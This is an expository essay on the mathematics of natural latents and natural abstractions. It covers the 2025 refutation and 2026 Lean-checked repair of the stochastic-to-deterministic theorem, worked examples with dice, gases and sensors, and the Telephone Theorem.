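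Suppose women score on average 0.3 standard deviations higher than men on a niceness scale. A randomly chosen woman then scores higher than a randomly chosen man only 58% of the time. With a thousand of each, the estimated difference is accurate to about 0.045 standard deviations, and removing one person typically moves a group's average by 0.001. Two halves of the sample, each with 500 women and 500 men, will almost certainly both show women scoring higher. The difference is therefore strongly redundant over large samples but barely detectable in pairs of people.

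This answers the objection, but it also changes who can be expected to share the concept. Two researchers with large surveys will agree about the difference, but two people who each know a dozen men and women may not, even if they are as careful as the researchers.

Another reader thought the problem was mediation instead. Some people, such as children or members of the same ethnic group, resemble each other more than they resemble humans in general. A latent that makes individual people independent has to include the statistics of all these subgroups, and the reader found this version of "human" ugly and not what the word is for. This seems to me a fair complaint about the word, though not about the mathematics, since a natural latent over people would be closer to everything a census could establish than to a dictionary definition.

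### Whose probabilities?

Lang's comment also raised a more basic problem. Nobody can physically resample a patch of a gear's metal. As Lang understood the procedure, someone forgets the data about one patch, predicts it from the other patches and their own understanding of physics, and draws a value from that prediction. He thought the universe probably contains no real randomness, so the probabilities must come from the observer. The resulting abstractions would then depend on the observer too, although natural abstractions are supposed not to.

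The die shows that the objection doesn't need its debatable premise about randomness. Alice has never seen the die, and for her the bias is the information that a thousand rolls share. Bob has watched it for millions of rolls and knows the bias almost exactly. When he redraws a roll, the other 999 make practically no difference, so once he has redrawn every roll, nothing is left of the original ones, and for him the thousand rolls share no information. A third person has filmed all the rolls and knows every result. Each of her redraws returns the original value, but she was never uncertain about the rolls.

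Wentworth told another reader to think of the analysis as taking place in a "God's eye" model, and expected that an agent inside the model could usefully measure only the model's natural abstractions. This helps only if the model's probabilities don't come from an observer. A complete description of a deterministic world, like the film of the rolls, would leave nothing to chance, so the model has to leave something out. For the result to be the same for everyone, that should be something no observer can track. The jitter of individual atoms in a gear is a good candidate, but the bias of a die is not, because an observer can estimate it from the rolls.

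The 2025 theorem avoids the question by assuming that both observers assign the same probabilities to the chunks. This concedes part of Lang's point, since it makes a natural latent relative to a shared set of predictions. For the die, the assumption matters less as the number of rolls grows. Suppose that Dora expects the die to be fair, as strongly as if she had already seen ten rolls of each face. If 250 of 999 rolls are sixes, Alice has a 25.0% chance of redrawing the last roll as a six, and Dora has a 24.6% chance. If only 3 of 11 rolls are sixes, their chances are 23.5% and 18.3%.

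Bob's case is also less damaging than it looks, because he and Alice have the same concept of bias. The number he already knows is the one she would learn from the rolls. If they pick up a new die from the same factory, both will be uncertain about its bias and will learn it from the rolls. The observer's knowledge affects how much is left to learn more than it affects the concept itself.

Natural abstractions might also depend on the observer's goals. In a published conversation, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) asked Wentworth whether they do, using pressure as an example. Resampling takes only a probability distribution and a division of the world into chunks, so goals don't enter directly, but someone has to choose the division. Lang, crediting Erik Jenner with the idea, pointed out that pencils are already high-level objects, so a person who starts with a list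 of pencils has done much of the abstracting before resampling anything.

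## The resampling theorem refuted in 2025 and what replaced it

Real systems almost never satisfy mediation and redundancy exactly, so the theory has to allow small errors, and a proof about small errors is useful only if they stay small from one step to the next. If each of three steps multiplies the error by at most nine, an initial error of 0.0001 bits grows to at most about 0.07 bits. If one step can multiply the error by any amount, the proof puts no limit on the final error, however small the initial one is. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof with such a step in August 2025 and took a year to replace it.

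### Redrawing every chunk once

The 2022 procedure redraws one chunk at a time to find information that never disappears. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell instead proposed a single round, in which each chunk gets a new value drawn from its distribution given the original values of all the others. The set of new values, X′, is the latent. In the flower field, the new height is a random height for the same species and the new colour is a random colour for that species, so X′ reveals the species and nothing else about the plant.

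X′ is a latent that can be calculated from the probabilities alone, without first guessing that the answer is a bias or a species. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the redundancy errors of X′ limit its mediation error, so only redundancy needs checking. They also proved that if some latent has errors ε_med and ε_red, then X′ misses strong redundancy by at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. So if X′ does badly, no other latent can do very much better. The proof needs at least three chunks.

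One test of this used 24 noisy measurements of one quantity, where the typical measurement error was half the quantity's spread. The quantity missed strong redundancy by 2.139 bits, and X′ missed it by 2.131. By the theorem, any latent that mediates perfectly between these measurements must miss strong redundancy by at least 2.13/7, or 0.30 bits.

### A working line and a dead one

The theorem about translating between observers assumes that they make identical predictions. Wentworth (2024) showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that nearly identical predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, are not enough.

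Suppose X₁ is a million random bits that go into a communication line and X₂ is the million bits that come out. If the line works, X₂ is a copy of X₁, and if it is dead, X₂ is unrelated noise. Alice gives a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the line being dead, and Bob gives the same probability to the line working.

For Alice, the million-bit message is a nearly perfect natural latent. It mediates exactly, and anyone can read it at either end unless the line is dead. That possibility adds a redundancy error of 1,000,000/2⁵⁰ bits, about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant latent, which contains no information, is just as good because it is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of the same size.

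Yet the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in each direction, because that is how much evidence either would need to accept the other's view. If neither had allowed any chance of being wrong, the divergence would have been a million bits in one direction and infinite in the other. Longer messages and smaller probabilities make the gap between the latents exponentially larger than the divergence, so no bound proportional to the divergence can hold.

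Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out, rightly it seems, that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can justifiably overturn a researcher's whole picture of how the brain works. Alice and Bob disagree about the most important fact in the example, and their 50-bit disagreement is small only compared with a million bits. It would also be short-lived. If the first hundred bits out of the line match those that went in, Bob's odds shift from 2⁵⁰ to 1 against a working line to 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favor, which makes him as sure as Alice was at the start.

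Wentworth found that latents built by redrawing each chunk work better. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob differ by only about 100 bits over what any given value of the latent implies about the messages. A month later he added a general bound for such latents, but called it mediocre because it grows with the number of chunks.

### Latents that contain noise

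X′ is still random when every chunk is known, so it can only be a stochastic natural latent. For two chunks, its redundancy errors are therefore I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), whereas those of a deterministic latent are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂).

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in August 2025, offered an everyday example. Below a certain temperature, a bathroom mirror fogs up and the person in front of it gets goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, the mirror provides no information about the skin. Once you know the state of the mirror, the skin provides hardly any more information about the temperature. But neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic latent. The deterministic latent is whether it is cold enough for fog. Another reader noticed that the example works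 only if fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted a theorem that would let them search for stochastic latents and then rely on deterministic ones. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because it is enough to look for three variables such that any one makes the other two independent. Once found, though, they are harder to reason about than deterministic latents, which contain no noise of their own.

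With no errors the theorem is easy to prove, because the Gács–Körner shared function is the deterministic latent. In April 2025, *$500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for a proof that covers small errors. It gives the example of a coin with its bias printed on a label, tossed in two batches of 200. The whole label is a stochastic latent, and its first binary digit, which shows whether the coin favours heads or tails, is meant to be a deterministic one. The example is doubtful because that digit, like the majority of Carol's flips, leaves out most of what the batches share.

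### The claim and the flaw

Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved the key step in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). They took a latent Λ that is redundant over X₁ and X₂ with small stochastic errors, and replaced its value with a new one, Λ′, drawn from its distribution given X₂ alone. By construction, X₁ then provides no information about Λ′ beyond what X₂ does. They claimed that X₁ is still nearly sufficient for Λ′, with an error at most nine times the original ones. This sounds obvious, because if X₁ and X₂ contain the same information about Λ, it shouldn't matter which of them supplies the new value.

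The proof of the main theorem started from such a redrawn latent. It then took a latent that was at least as good and could not be improved on any condition without making another worse, and merged the values that led to the same predictions about a chunk. The merged latent was a function of one chunk. Wentworth and Lorell expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward", and rewrote their main paper around deterministic latents because of it.

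Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the reward. Instead, they worked through the published proof, hoping to improve its bounds, and found the mistake after about 20 hours. They reported it in October 2025.

The argument for the factor of nine first replaces the latent Λ with one that keeps its value one time in a million and is otherwise blank. This shrinks all the errors by a factor of a million without changing their ratios, so it is enough to prove the bound for very small errors. For distributions that are nearly the same, the Kullback–Leibler divergence behaves like a squared distance in ordinary geometry, so the argument can finish by adding up three short distances.

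But dilution makes the errors small without making the distributions similar. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 1% and another gives it 3%, the diluted probabilities are 1 and 3 in a hundred million. The second is still three times the first, and the geometric approximation requires that ratio to be close to one.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample, in which the error after redrawing was more than ten times the larger of the original errors. Both teams had seen such cases in their numerical searches and attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen spent a day looking for a bug in his code before he reconsidered, and exact arithmetic then confirmed the result. The two teams soon found counterexamples in which this ratio grows without limit.

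A simpler case shows how this can happen. A kitchen and a hall each have a sensor that reads hot or cold. Half the time both read hot. The rest of the time both read cold, except that once in two million readings the kitchen reads cold and the hall reads hot. The latent is a buzzer that sounds with a probability of one in a thousand when the kitchen reads hot, and never when it reads cold.

The kitchen reading contains all the information there is about the buzzer, and the hall reading contains nearly as much. On a mismatch, someone who sees only the hall reading gives the buzzer a probability of almost one in a thousand of sounding, when it can't sound. Because that probability is so low, the error is only about 0.0014 bits per mismatch.

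Redrawing the buzzer from the hall reading lets it sound on a mismatch, with a probability of one in a thousand. Someone who sees only a cold kitchen puts the chance of it sounding at one in a billion, a million times too low. The error per mismatch rises to 0.02 bits, 13.8 times the original and more than the factor of nine allows. The multiplier is the natural logarithm of that millionfold underestimate, so it grows without limit as mismatches become rarer. At one mismatch in two trillion readings, it is 27.6.

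The Kullback–Leibler divergence fails here because it weights each outcome by its probability under one of the two distributions. The original errors use the original distribution, in which the buzzer never sounds on a mismatch, so they give that combination no weight. Redrawing makes the combination possible, and a reader who sees only the kitchen is badly surprised by it.

Wentworth and Lorell accepted the refutation within days. They were more than 80% confident that it was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The flaw was fatal to the link between the two kinds of latent and to the claim that a theory of deterministic latents loses no generality. It didn't affect the central theorem, that a mediator determines every redundant latent, because the proof of that theorem doesn't use resampling. They also salvaged a weaker result. If someone draws a latent from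 one chunk and then redraws it from the other, the original distribution's divergence from the result is at most the sum of the two original errors.

### Changing the yardstick

Two weeks after Gillen and Harwood's report, Lorell (2025) published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

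JS(U‖V) = ½ KL(U‖M) + ½ KL(V‖M), where M = (U + V)/2

The average of the two distributions gives every outcome at least half the probability that either one does, so using it in place of either adds at most one bit of surprise to any outcome. The square root of the divergence is also a true distance, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

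Let ε₁, ε₂ and ε_med be the two redundancy errors and the mediation error on this measure, and redraw the latent from X₁. Its redundancy error with respect to X₁ is zero, and the others are at most

(2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for redundancy with respect to X₂

(2√ε₁ + √ε_med)² for mediation

The redundancy bound comes from adding distances. The original latent is √ε₁ away from the one drawn from X₁ and √ε₂ away from the one drawn from X₂, so those two are at most √ε₁ + √ε₂ apart. Drawing again from X₂ adds at most another √ε₁, because putting two distributions through the same random process can't move them further apart. If all the original errors equal ε, the total distance is at most 3√ε, and squaring it gives a bound of 9ε, the same factor of nine that Wentworth and Lorell had first claimed.

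On this measure, redrawing the buzzer from the hall only doubles its error, while the theorem allows it to quadruple. The measure also changes the result for the dead line, where Alice's and Bob's predictions are no longer close. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is almost one bit, the maximum, because a single transmission would show which of them was right.

Lorell was unsure whether to switch the whole theory to the new measure, which he found somewhat ad hoc. A reader argued for keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it measures how much an observer loses by predicting with the wrong distribution, and natural latents are supposed to be concepts that good predictors converge on. This is a strong reason to want the original theorem, which the repair did not restore.

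### Is there always a deterministic latent?

Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original question and came to believe the theorem was true even though its proof was wrong. Harwood (2025) pointed out that the two deterministic latents from the clerk's example, a copy of one chunk and a constant, are available for every pair of chunks. The copy is good when the chunks are very strongly related, and the constant is good when they are very weakly related.

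The clerk's record with a 10% error rate falls in between. Its best deterministic latent is the coin, with an error of 0.469 bits. A stochastic latent does better if it matches the coin and the record about 96% of the time when they agree and is a fresh coin toss when they disagree. Its three errors add up to about 0.27 bits, so requiring a deterministic latent multiplies the error by about 1.75.

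In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Gillen and Harwood found a worst case of about 1.82 for two-valued chunks, and long searches over three-valued chunks found nothing worse. They hoped to prove that a stochastic latent can't do much better than the best of the copies and the constant. A reader showed that this doesn't hold in general, using two strings that share their first half and have independent second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, but the copies and the constant each have an error equal to the number of bits in the shared half.

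Lorell announced a proof of the theorem on 11 August 2026. He had spent about a month getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For any two chunks with finitely many values and any latent Λ, there is a deterministic function f of the chunks such that

I(X₁; X₂ | f) + H(f | X₁) + H(f | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)]

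with C = 1771. All the errors are Kullback–Leibler errors, as in the original conjecture. A reader who had earlier written out the conjecture in Lean by hand connected Lorell's proof to that version and ran it through a stricter checker, and it passed. That makes it unlikely that the models proved something other than what Lorell intended, which was the natural worry.

Others then lowered the constant to 698 and later to 96. One contributor's construction apparently shows that it can't be lower than 1.948. The same contributor, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of chunks, with a constant that depends on that number. The proof covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and everything between them.

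A stricter version of the theorem is false. It would have required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, with limited growth in the redundancy error. A reader posted the counterexample, which came from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 and again uses a coin and its faulty record. The stochastic latent copies the coin one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. If the record has a 10% error rate, this latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly more than the stricter version allows. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of the stochastic one, and rarer copying makes the ratio arbitrarily large. The stochastic latent does better because it can mix a copy with a constant, which a deterministic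 latent cannot do. The failure disappears if the mediation error is allowed to rise slightly.

The theorem restores the link that failed in 2025, but its constant of 96 makes it informative only when the stochastic latent's errors are very small. A constant latent already has a total error no greater than the mutual information, so the theorem adds something only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/96 of the mutual information. Suppose two chunks share 10 bits and a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. Some deterministic latent then has a total error of at most 0.96 bits, so it explains at least nine of the 10 shared bits. The original constant of 1771 would give a limit of 17.7 bits, which is weaker than the 10 bits a constant latent already guarantees. If the true constant is about two, as the searches suggest, the limit is 0.02 bits.

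Sometimes the outcome is good even though the theorem provides no guarantee. For Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, the latent with ten ranges has a total error only 1.44 times that of the exact bias.

Lorell's proof doesn't provide a practical way to find the function f, and he hopes for a shorter proof that does. The claim about redrawing a latent from one chunk remains false for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem also concerns a single distribution, so it does not help Alice and Bob with their communication line. It also gives no reason to expect that a particular system has a stochastic natural latent.

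## A gas in a box: temperature, pressure and conserved quantities

The theorems so far give no reason to expect that a particular system has a natural latent, but physics gives one for a gas in a closed container. Temperature measures the average energy of motion of the molecules, and it is the same everywhere once the gas has reached equilibrium. Wentworth and Lorell use temperature as their standard example of a natural latent, with well-separated regions of the gas as the chunks. Any one region gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant across regions. It also mediates between them, because once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region provides practically no information about another.

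Wentworth and Lorell attribute this independence to chaos, which makes small errors grow quickly. A molecule of air travels about 180 times its diameter between collisions, so an error in its path grows roughly 200-fold with each collision. Someone who knew every position to a ten-billionth of a molecule's width would lose track of the molecules after four or five collisions, in less than a billionth of a second.

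The best remaining description is the Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The energy of motion is a sum over molecules, so the velocity part of the distribution is a product of one factor per molecule, and the velocities are exactly independent given T. The positions are nearly independent too, because molecules in air interact only within about a nanometre. Regions compared at the same moment can therefore be quite close together and still be nearly independent given T. Distance matters more when the regions are compared at different times, because molecules and sound can travel between them.

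The latent has to be the temperature rather than the exact total energy, because the exact total and the energies of all regions but one determine the last region's energy by subtraction. Likewise, the exact frequencies of a die's faces and all rolls but one determine the last roll. Given the total, the dependence between two small regions in a large box is negligible.

### Estimating temperature, pressure and wind

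Each molecule's velocity has three components, one for each direction in space. In a gas at rest, every component has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance kT/m, where m is the mass of a molecule. An observer who measures the speeds v of n molecules can therefore estimate the temperature as

T_est = (m / 3kn) · Σ v²

This is an average of 3n squared components. The square of a normal variable with mean zero has a standard deviation √2 times its mean, and averaging 3n independent squares divides this by √(3n). So

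relative error = √2 / √(3n) = √(2/(3n))

Pressure in a thin gas equals kT times the number of molecules per unit volume, so the observer also has to count the molecules in the region. The count varies by about √n, a relative error of 1/√n. The squares of the relative errors in count and temperature add, so the relative error in pressure is √(1/n + 2/(3n)), or √(5/(3n)).

The observer can estimate the velocity of a moving gas by averaging the velocities of n molecules, as with the patches of the gear. In air at 300 K (27 °C), a molecule's thermal velocity in any given direction is typically about 290 metres per second, so the error in the average is typically about 290/√n metres per second. The table gives typical errors at that temperature and normal atmospheric pressure.

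| Region | Temperature | Pressure | Velocity of the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 molecules | 8.2% (24 K) | 13% | 29 m/s |
| 1 million molecules | 0.08% (0.24 K) | 0.13% | 0.29 m/s |
| 1 cubic micrometre of air (24 million molecules) | 0.017% (0.05 K) | 0.026% | 0.06 m/s |

A hundred molecules can't reveal a breeze of 5 metres per second, but a cubic micrometre of air gives its speed to about 1%.

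Pressure needs a correction for height. Air pressure falls by about 12 pascals per metre, and a cubic micrometre gives the pressure to within 26 pascals, so the difference between the floor and the ceiling of an ordinary room is about as large as the error. Larger regions give more precise estimates, which would clearly differ with height. The definition of redundancy allows for this because each chunk can have its own function fᵢ. An observer who knows a region's height can use its pressure to work out the pressure at floor level.

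### The smallest useful region

The error shrinks smoothly as regions grow, so there is no sharp minimum size. A cube of air 10 nanometres wide holds about 24 molecules and gives the temperature to within 17%, while a cube 65 nanometres wide gives it to within 1%. Air molecules also travel about 65 nanometres between collisions, so they mostly cross smaller regions without hitting each other. It therefore makes little sense to treat a smaller region as having settled at its own temperature.

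The size of region needed to estimate the temperature usefully also depends on what the observer already knows. If the observer is uncertain of the temperature by about 10 K, a region starts to be useful when the error of an estimate made from it falls to about 10 K, which takes 600 molecules, or a cube 29 nanometres wide. With the same initial uncertainty, two separate cubic micrometres of gas share about 7.2 bits of information about the temperature.

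Even here, no simple latent captures the shared information perfectly. If the latent is the temperature rounded to a whole degree, a cubic micrometre of gas leaves only 0.13 bits of uncertainty about it, but the latent fails to explain about 2 of the 7.2 shared bits. Finer rounding involves the same trade-off as narrower ranges for a coin's bias. The exact temperature, like the exact bias, mediates perfectly but falls half a bit short of perfect redundancy. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent in the same sense as the bias, but is estimated from far more data.

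### How regions come to agree

Suppose two equal regions of gas are at 310 K and 290 K, and they swap 1% of their molecules. The molecules leaving the hot region carry more energy than those arriving, so the hot region cools to 309.8 K and the cold one warms to 290.2 K. Each swap reduces the temperature difference by 2%, so the difference halves after about 34 swaps. The average stays at 300 K because the swaps conserve total energy.

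Molecules in a real gas keep colliding instead of crossing the box directly, so the time a temperature difference takes to even out grows with the square of the distance. In still air with insulated walls, the slowest-fading difference takes half a second to shrink to about a third in a box 1 centimetre wide, 46 seconds in a box 10 centimetres wide and a little over an hour in a box 1 metre wide. Air currents usually make this much faster.

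Pressure differences travel at the speed of sound, which takes about 3 milliseconds to cross a metre, though the gas may slosh back and forth before it settles. Momentum spreads between neighbouring layers of gas through collisions, about as fast as heat does. In a stationary box the walls absorb the momentum, so every region ends up with zero velocity. In a closed railway carriage every region ends up with the velocity of the train, which a passenger's instruments could in principle measure from any cubic micrometre of the air to within 6 centimetres per second.

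### Two meanings of "conserved"

Physicists call a quantity conserved if it doesn't change with time. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, information is conserved if it survives resampling, meaning you can discard one chunk and still compute the information from the others. The two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* appeals to Noether's theorem, which links each conserved quantity in mechanics to a symmetry, and concludes that "sufficient statistics = conserved quantities = symmetries". A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the data's information about some unknown quantity.

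The total energy of a gas in a sealed, insulated box never changes, but an observer measuring a small region can find only the energy density, to about the same precision as the pressure. To find the total, the observer also needs the volume, because a one-litre bottle and a two-litre bottle of the same gas can have the same energy density while the larger one contains twice as much energy.

If no chemical reactions occur, the number of molecules in the box is also fixed, and so is its parity (whether it is even or odd). Only the whole box determines the parity. An observer who had counted every molecule outside one cubic micrometre would still consider an odd and an even total equally likely.

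A quantity can also be redundant across space without being conserved in time. If a heater slowly warms a well-stirred room, every region has the same temperature at any moment, but that temperature keeps rising.

The two meanings are related, because if the chunks are the states of the whole gas at different moments, a quantity that never changes can be computed from every chunk. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* uses average energy as the natural latent between the states of an isolated gas at two well-separated times. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any process that has a timescale on which one part of the state almost certainly persists while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed. For example, after hot gas has spent a minute in a vacuum flask, its molecules' positions are practically unrelated to where they started, but its temperature has barely changed, so the temperature is a natural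 latent between the two moments. After a month, the gas is at room temperature whatever its starting temperature, so the two moments no longer share that information.

*Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* explains why chaos leaves little besides conserved quantities predictable. Suppose a function takes a million bits and returns one, with a coin toss deciding the output for each possible input. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the input bits still has only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ bits of information about the output, because the 2⁵⁰ possible completions give almost equal numbers of zeros and ones. Predicting a gas far ahead is similar, because the answer depends on ever more distant digits of the starting positions. Energy stays predictable because the motion doesn't amplify errors in it. The essay concludes that even a superintelligence would measure the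 energy and use the Boltzmann distribution for everything else.

This is convincing for a gas, but conservation explains less than it seems to. The parity of the number of molecules is also conserved, and nobody would use it to describe a gas. Energy is useful because a small error in measuring it stays small, and because a small part of the gas is enough to estimate the energy density.

### Why the summary is a sum

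Energy is a sum of contributions from individual molecules. There is an argument that this is typical, so that most of the information shared by many parts should take the form of such sums. It starts from a theorem that Koopman, Pitman and Darmois proved separately in the 1930s. Suppose somebody wants to estimate an unknown Θ from many independent draws from the same distribution. A summary of the data with a fixed number of entries can keep everything relevant to Θ, however much data arrives, only if the distribution has the exponential form

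P[x | Θ] = h(x) · exp(G(Θ) · g(x)) / Z(Θ)

The summary is then the sum of g(xᵢ) over all draws. G and g are lists of equal length, h is a background weighting that does not depend on Θ, and Z makes the probabilities add to one.

The reason is easiest to see in logarithms. Each draw adds its own term to the log-likelihood, which is a curve over the possible values of Θ. Adding up n arbitrary curves would generally produce a curve that takes about n numbers to describe. If D numbers are always enough, then apart from a constant, every draw must contribute a mixture of the same D curves, and the summary just adds up the mixing weights. For a gas, comparing temperature T with a reference temperature T₀, a molecule with speed v contributes

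−(mv²/2) · (1/kT − 1/kT₀) − (3/2) ln(T/T₀)

The speed enters the distribution only through the energy mv²/2, so an observer needs only the total energy of the molecules and their number to estimate the temperature. Some distributions have no such summary. If measurement errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers, nobody can compress the measurements into a few numbers without losing information about the true value.

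The exponential form is also the distribution that assumes the least. Take the Boltzmann distribution P and any other distribution Q with the same average energy. Since ln P is a constant minus E/kT, its average is the same under both distributions. It follows that

KL(Q‖P) = H(P) − H(Q)

A divergence is never negative, so P has at least as much entropy as Q. Someone who knows only the average energy and wants to add no other assumptions should therefore use P. The same proof works for any exponential form in which h is constant. If h varies, the proof applies to entropy relative to h instead.

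*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, an essay by Wentworth, extends the theorem to variables that differ from each other and interact, as long as each one directly affects only a few others. Some variables may be exceptions that don't fit the exponential form. If the variables are independent given Θ, there are at most D exceptions for a summary of D numbers. If they interact, the neighbours of those variables can be exceptions too. A circuit of logic gates with two inputs and two outputs each has fewer than 36D exceptions, which is negligible if the circuit has a billion gates. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* combined this result with resampling to try to make natural abstractions practical to compute, since an algorithm would only have to look for sums of local terms.

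This argument has gaps, some of which readers of the essay pointed out. The theorem assumes that the set of possible values doesn't depend on Θ. If a variable is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and an unknown limit, the largest observed value is a complete summary of the data, and it isn't a sum. This applies to the gas, because an observer who knows only the molecules' positions would estimate the length of the box from the molecule farthest along it. The theorem also assumes that the summary varies smoothly with the data. Otherwise, interleaving the digits of a thousand numbers into one would count as a one-number summary.

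Wentworth expected small violations of the assumptions to cause only small violations of the conclusion, but the essay does not prove a bound. The most important limitation is that the theorem describes the form a short summary must take if one exists, but doesn't show that one exists. Lang found the same gap in Wentworth's resampling theorem. For a gas, the short summary comes from the physics of energy exchange.

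### A gas with a hot end

Suppose a gas lies between two horizontal plates 10 centimetres apart, the lower at 280 K and the upper at 320 K. Since the hot gas is already on top, it doesn't rise, and the temperature settles into a nearly linear increase with height. Regions at different heights have different temperatures, so the gas has no single temperature.

If an observer doesn't know the temperatures of the plates, two numbers describe the whole gas, such as the temperature at the middle and the gradient. From a cubic micrometre of gas, the observer can estimate the local temperature to within 0.05 K, but the temperature changes by only 0.0004 K across the cube, so it gives no useful information about the gradient. The gradient becomes detectable in a cube about 12 micrometres wide. A cube 0.1 millimetres wide gives the gradient to about 0.5%, which lets an observer who knows the cube's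 height estimate the temperature of the most distant plate to within about 0.2 K. Larger chunks restore the redundancy, and the natural latent is then two numbers instead of one.

This works only because the straight-line profile lets an observer extrapolate. Weather makes temperature vary irregularly across the atmosphere, so the air in one street gives a good estimate of the temperature in the next street but a poor one of the temperature in another country. Information about temperature is then shared only within a neighbourhood, which has vague boundaries.

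### A gas whose temperature is already known

If a thermostat holds the gas at a temperature the observer knows exactly, the regions share no information, just as a thousand rolls shared none for Bob, who already knew the die's bias. The natural latent is then a constant.

An observer never knows the temperature exactly, however, so large enough regions can still share information about it. If the observer knows it to within a thousandth of a degree, two regions of one cubic micrometre each share only about a ten-millionth of a bit about it, compared with 7.2 bits when the uncertainty was 10 K. Two regions of one cubic millimetre each still share about 8.8 bits, because each gives the temperature with an error of less than two millionths of a degree. The thermostat has raised the size of a useful region to about 14 micrometres across without changing which quantity the regions share information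 about.

### Is pressure natural only for some goals?

Soto suggested to Wentworth that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be useless to someone who cared about the exact position of one particle. Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything that measurements of a gas reveal about its state at a much later time. That state includes the particle's position, so the same three quantities are a sufficient summary for predicting it. Soto objected that pressure provides no information about where the particle is. Wentworth answered that an observer's goals don't determine what can be predicted. Measurements have limited precision and chaos amplifies the errors, so the observer can choose only which parts of the summary to discard.

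Both are partly right, because a goal can shorten the list of quantities but doesn't add to it. Of the three quantities, only the volume helps someone who wants to know the particle's position, since it limits where the particle can be. That person could ignore the pressure and the temperature, but would have nothing better to replace them with.

Soto then concluded that the summary depends on an observer's sensors, because different sensors could give different starting measurements, and Wentworth agreed. This dependence matters very little for a gas, because predicting a molecule's position a microsecond ahead means following it through about 7,000 collisions, which would take starting measurements accurate to around 16,000 decimal places.

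Wentworth also argued that some goals make it useful to learn abstractions in general. In a game that reveals its winning conditions only near the end, a player benefits from gathering information and resources that will be useful whatever the conditions turn out to be. He expected people and other general-purpose reasoners to be able to learn almost any natural abstraction when they need it, even if they don't normally track it. That is plausible for pressure, which people learned to measure only late in their history, but the physics of a gas doesn't establish what minds can learn.

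## Chains, trees and magnets: does local interaction produce redundancy?

A gas settles at one temperature because its molecules keep exchanging energy while the total stays fixed. Wentworth wanted a more general reason to expect redundancy, one that would also cover gears and trees, and he looked for it in locality. Each small region of the world directly affects only its neighbours, so any influence on a distant place has to pass through the regions in between. His Telephone Theorem (2021) describes what information gets through. He named it after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line and little of it reaches the end.

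### Layers around a toaster

Someone estimating a toaster's temperature from the air across the kitchen can model the air around the toaster as nested layers. M₀ is the state of the toaster and Mₙ is the state of layer n. Each layer is a Markov blanket, meaning that once its full state is known, nothing inside it gives any further information about what lies outside. That state has to cover the whole surface for the whole period of interest, or heat could pass through the layer unrecorded before or after the measurement.

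The layers form a chain in which each depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Information about the toaster can therefore only fall:

I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

A quantity that never rises and can't go below zero must settle at some level, so the losses eventually become negligible. By the chain rule, the loss between layer n and a later layer n + k is

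I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ)

Once this is close to zero, an observer who has measured the outer layer learns almost nothing more about the toaster by measuring the inner one. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the probabilities that an observer assigns to the possible states of the toaster after seeing layer n. Far enough out, fₙ(Mₙ) ≈ fₙ₊ₖ(Mₙ₊ₖ), so both layers lead to nearly the same conclusions. An observer can therefore calculate any information that survives indefinitely from any distant layer. This information is a deterministic constraint between layers, like the shared function that Gács and Körner studied.

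A reader found this close to a tautology, and the proof is short. The result is useful because researchers can look for the constraints between neighbouring layers, which is much easier than calculating how every part of a large system depends on every other part.

The constraints usually become exact only in the limit. Wentworth gave the example of someone who cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a third, throws the third away, cuts two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Each cut has an independent error of typical size σ. After n generations there are 2ⁿ strings, and the variance of their average around the original length is

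σ² (1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ² (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

The average is at least as good as one direct measurement of the original, however many generations have passed. The averages of the tenth and eleventh generations differ by only about 0.02σ, and those of later consecutive generations differ by less, but they are never exactly equal.

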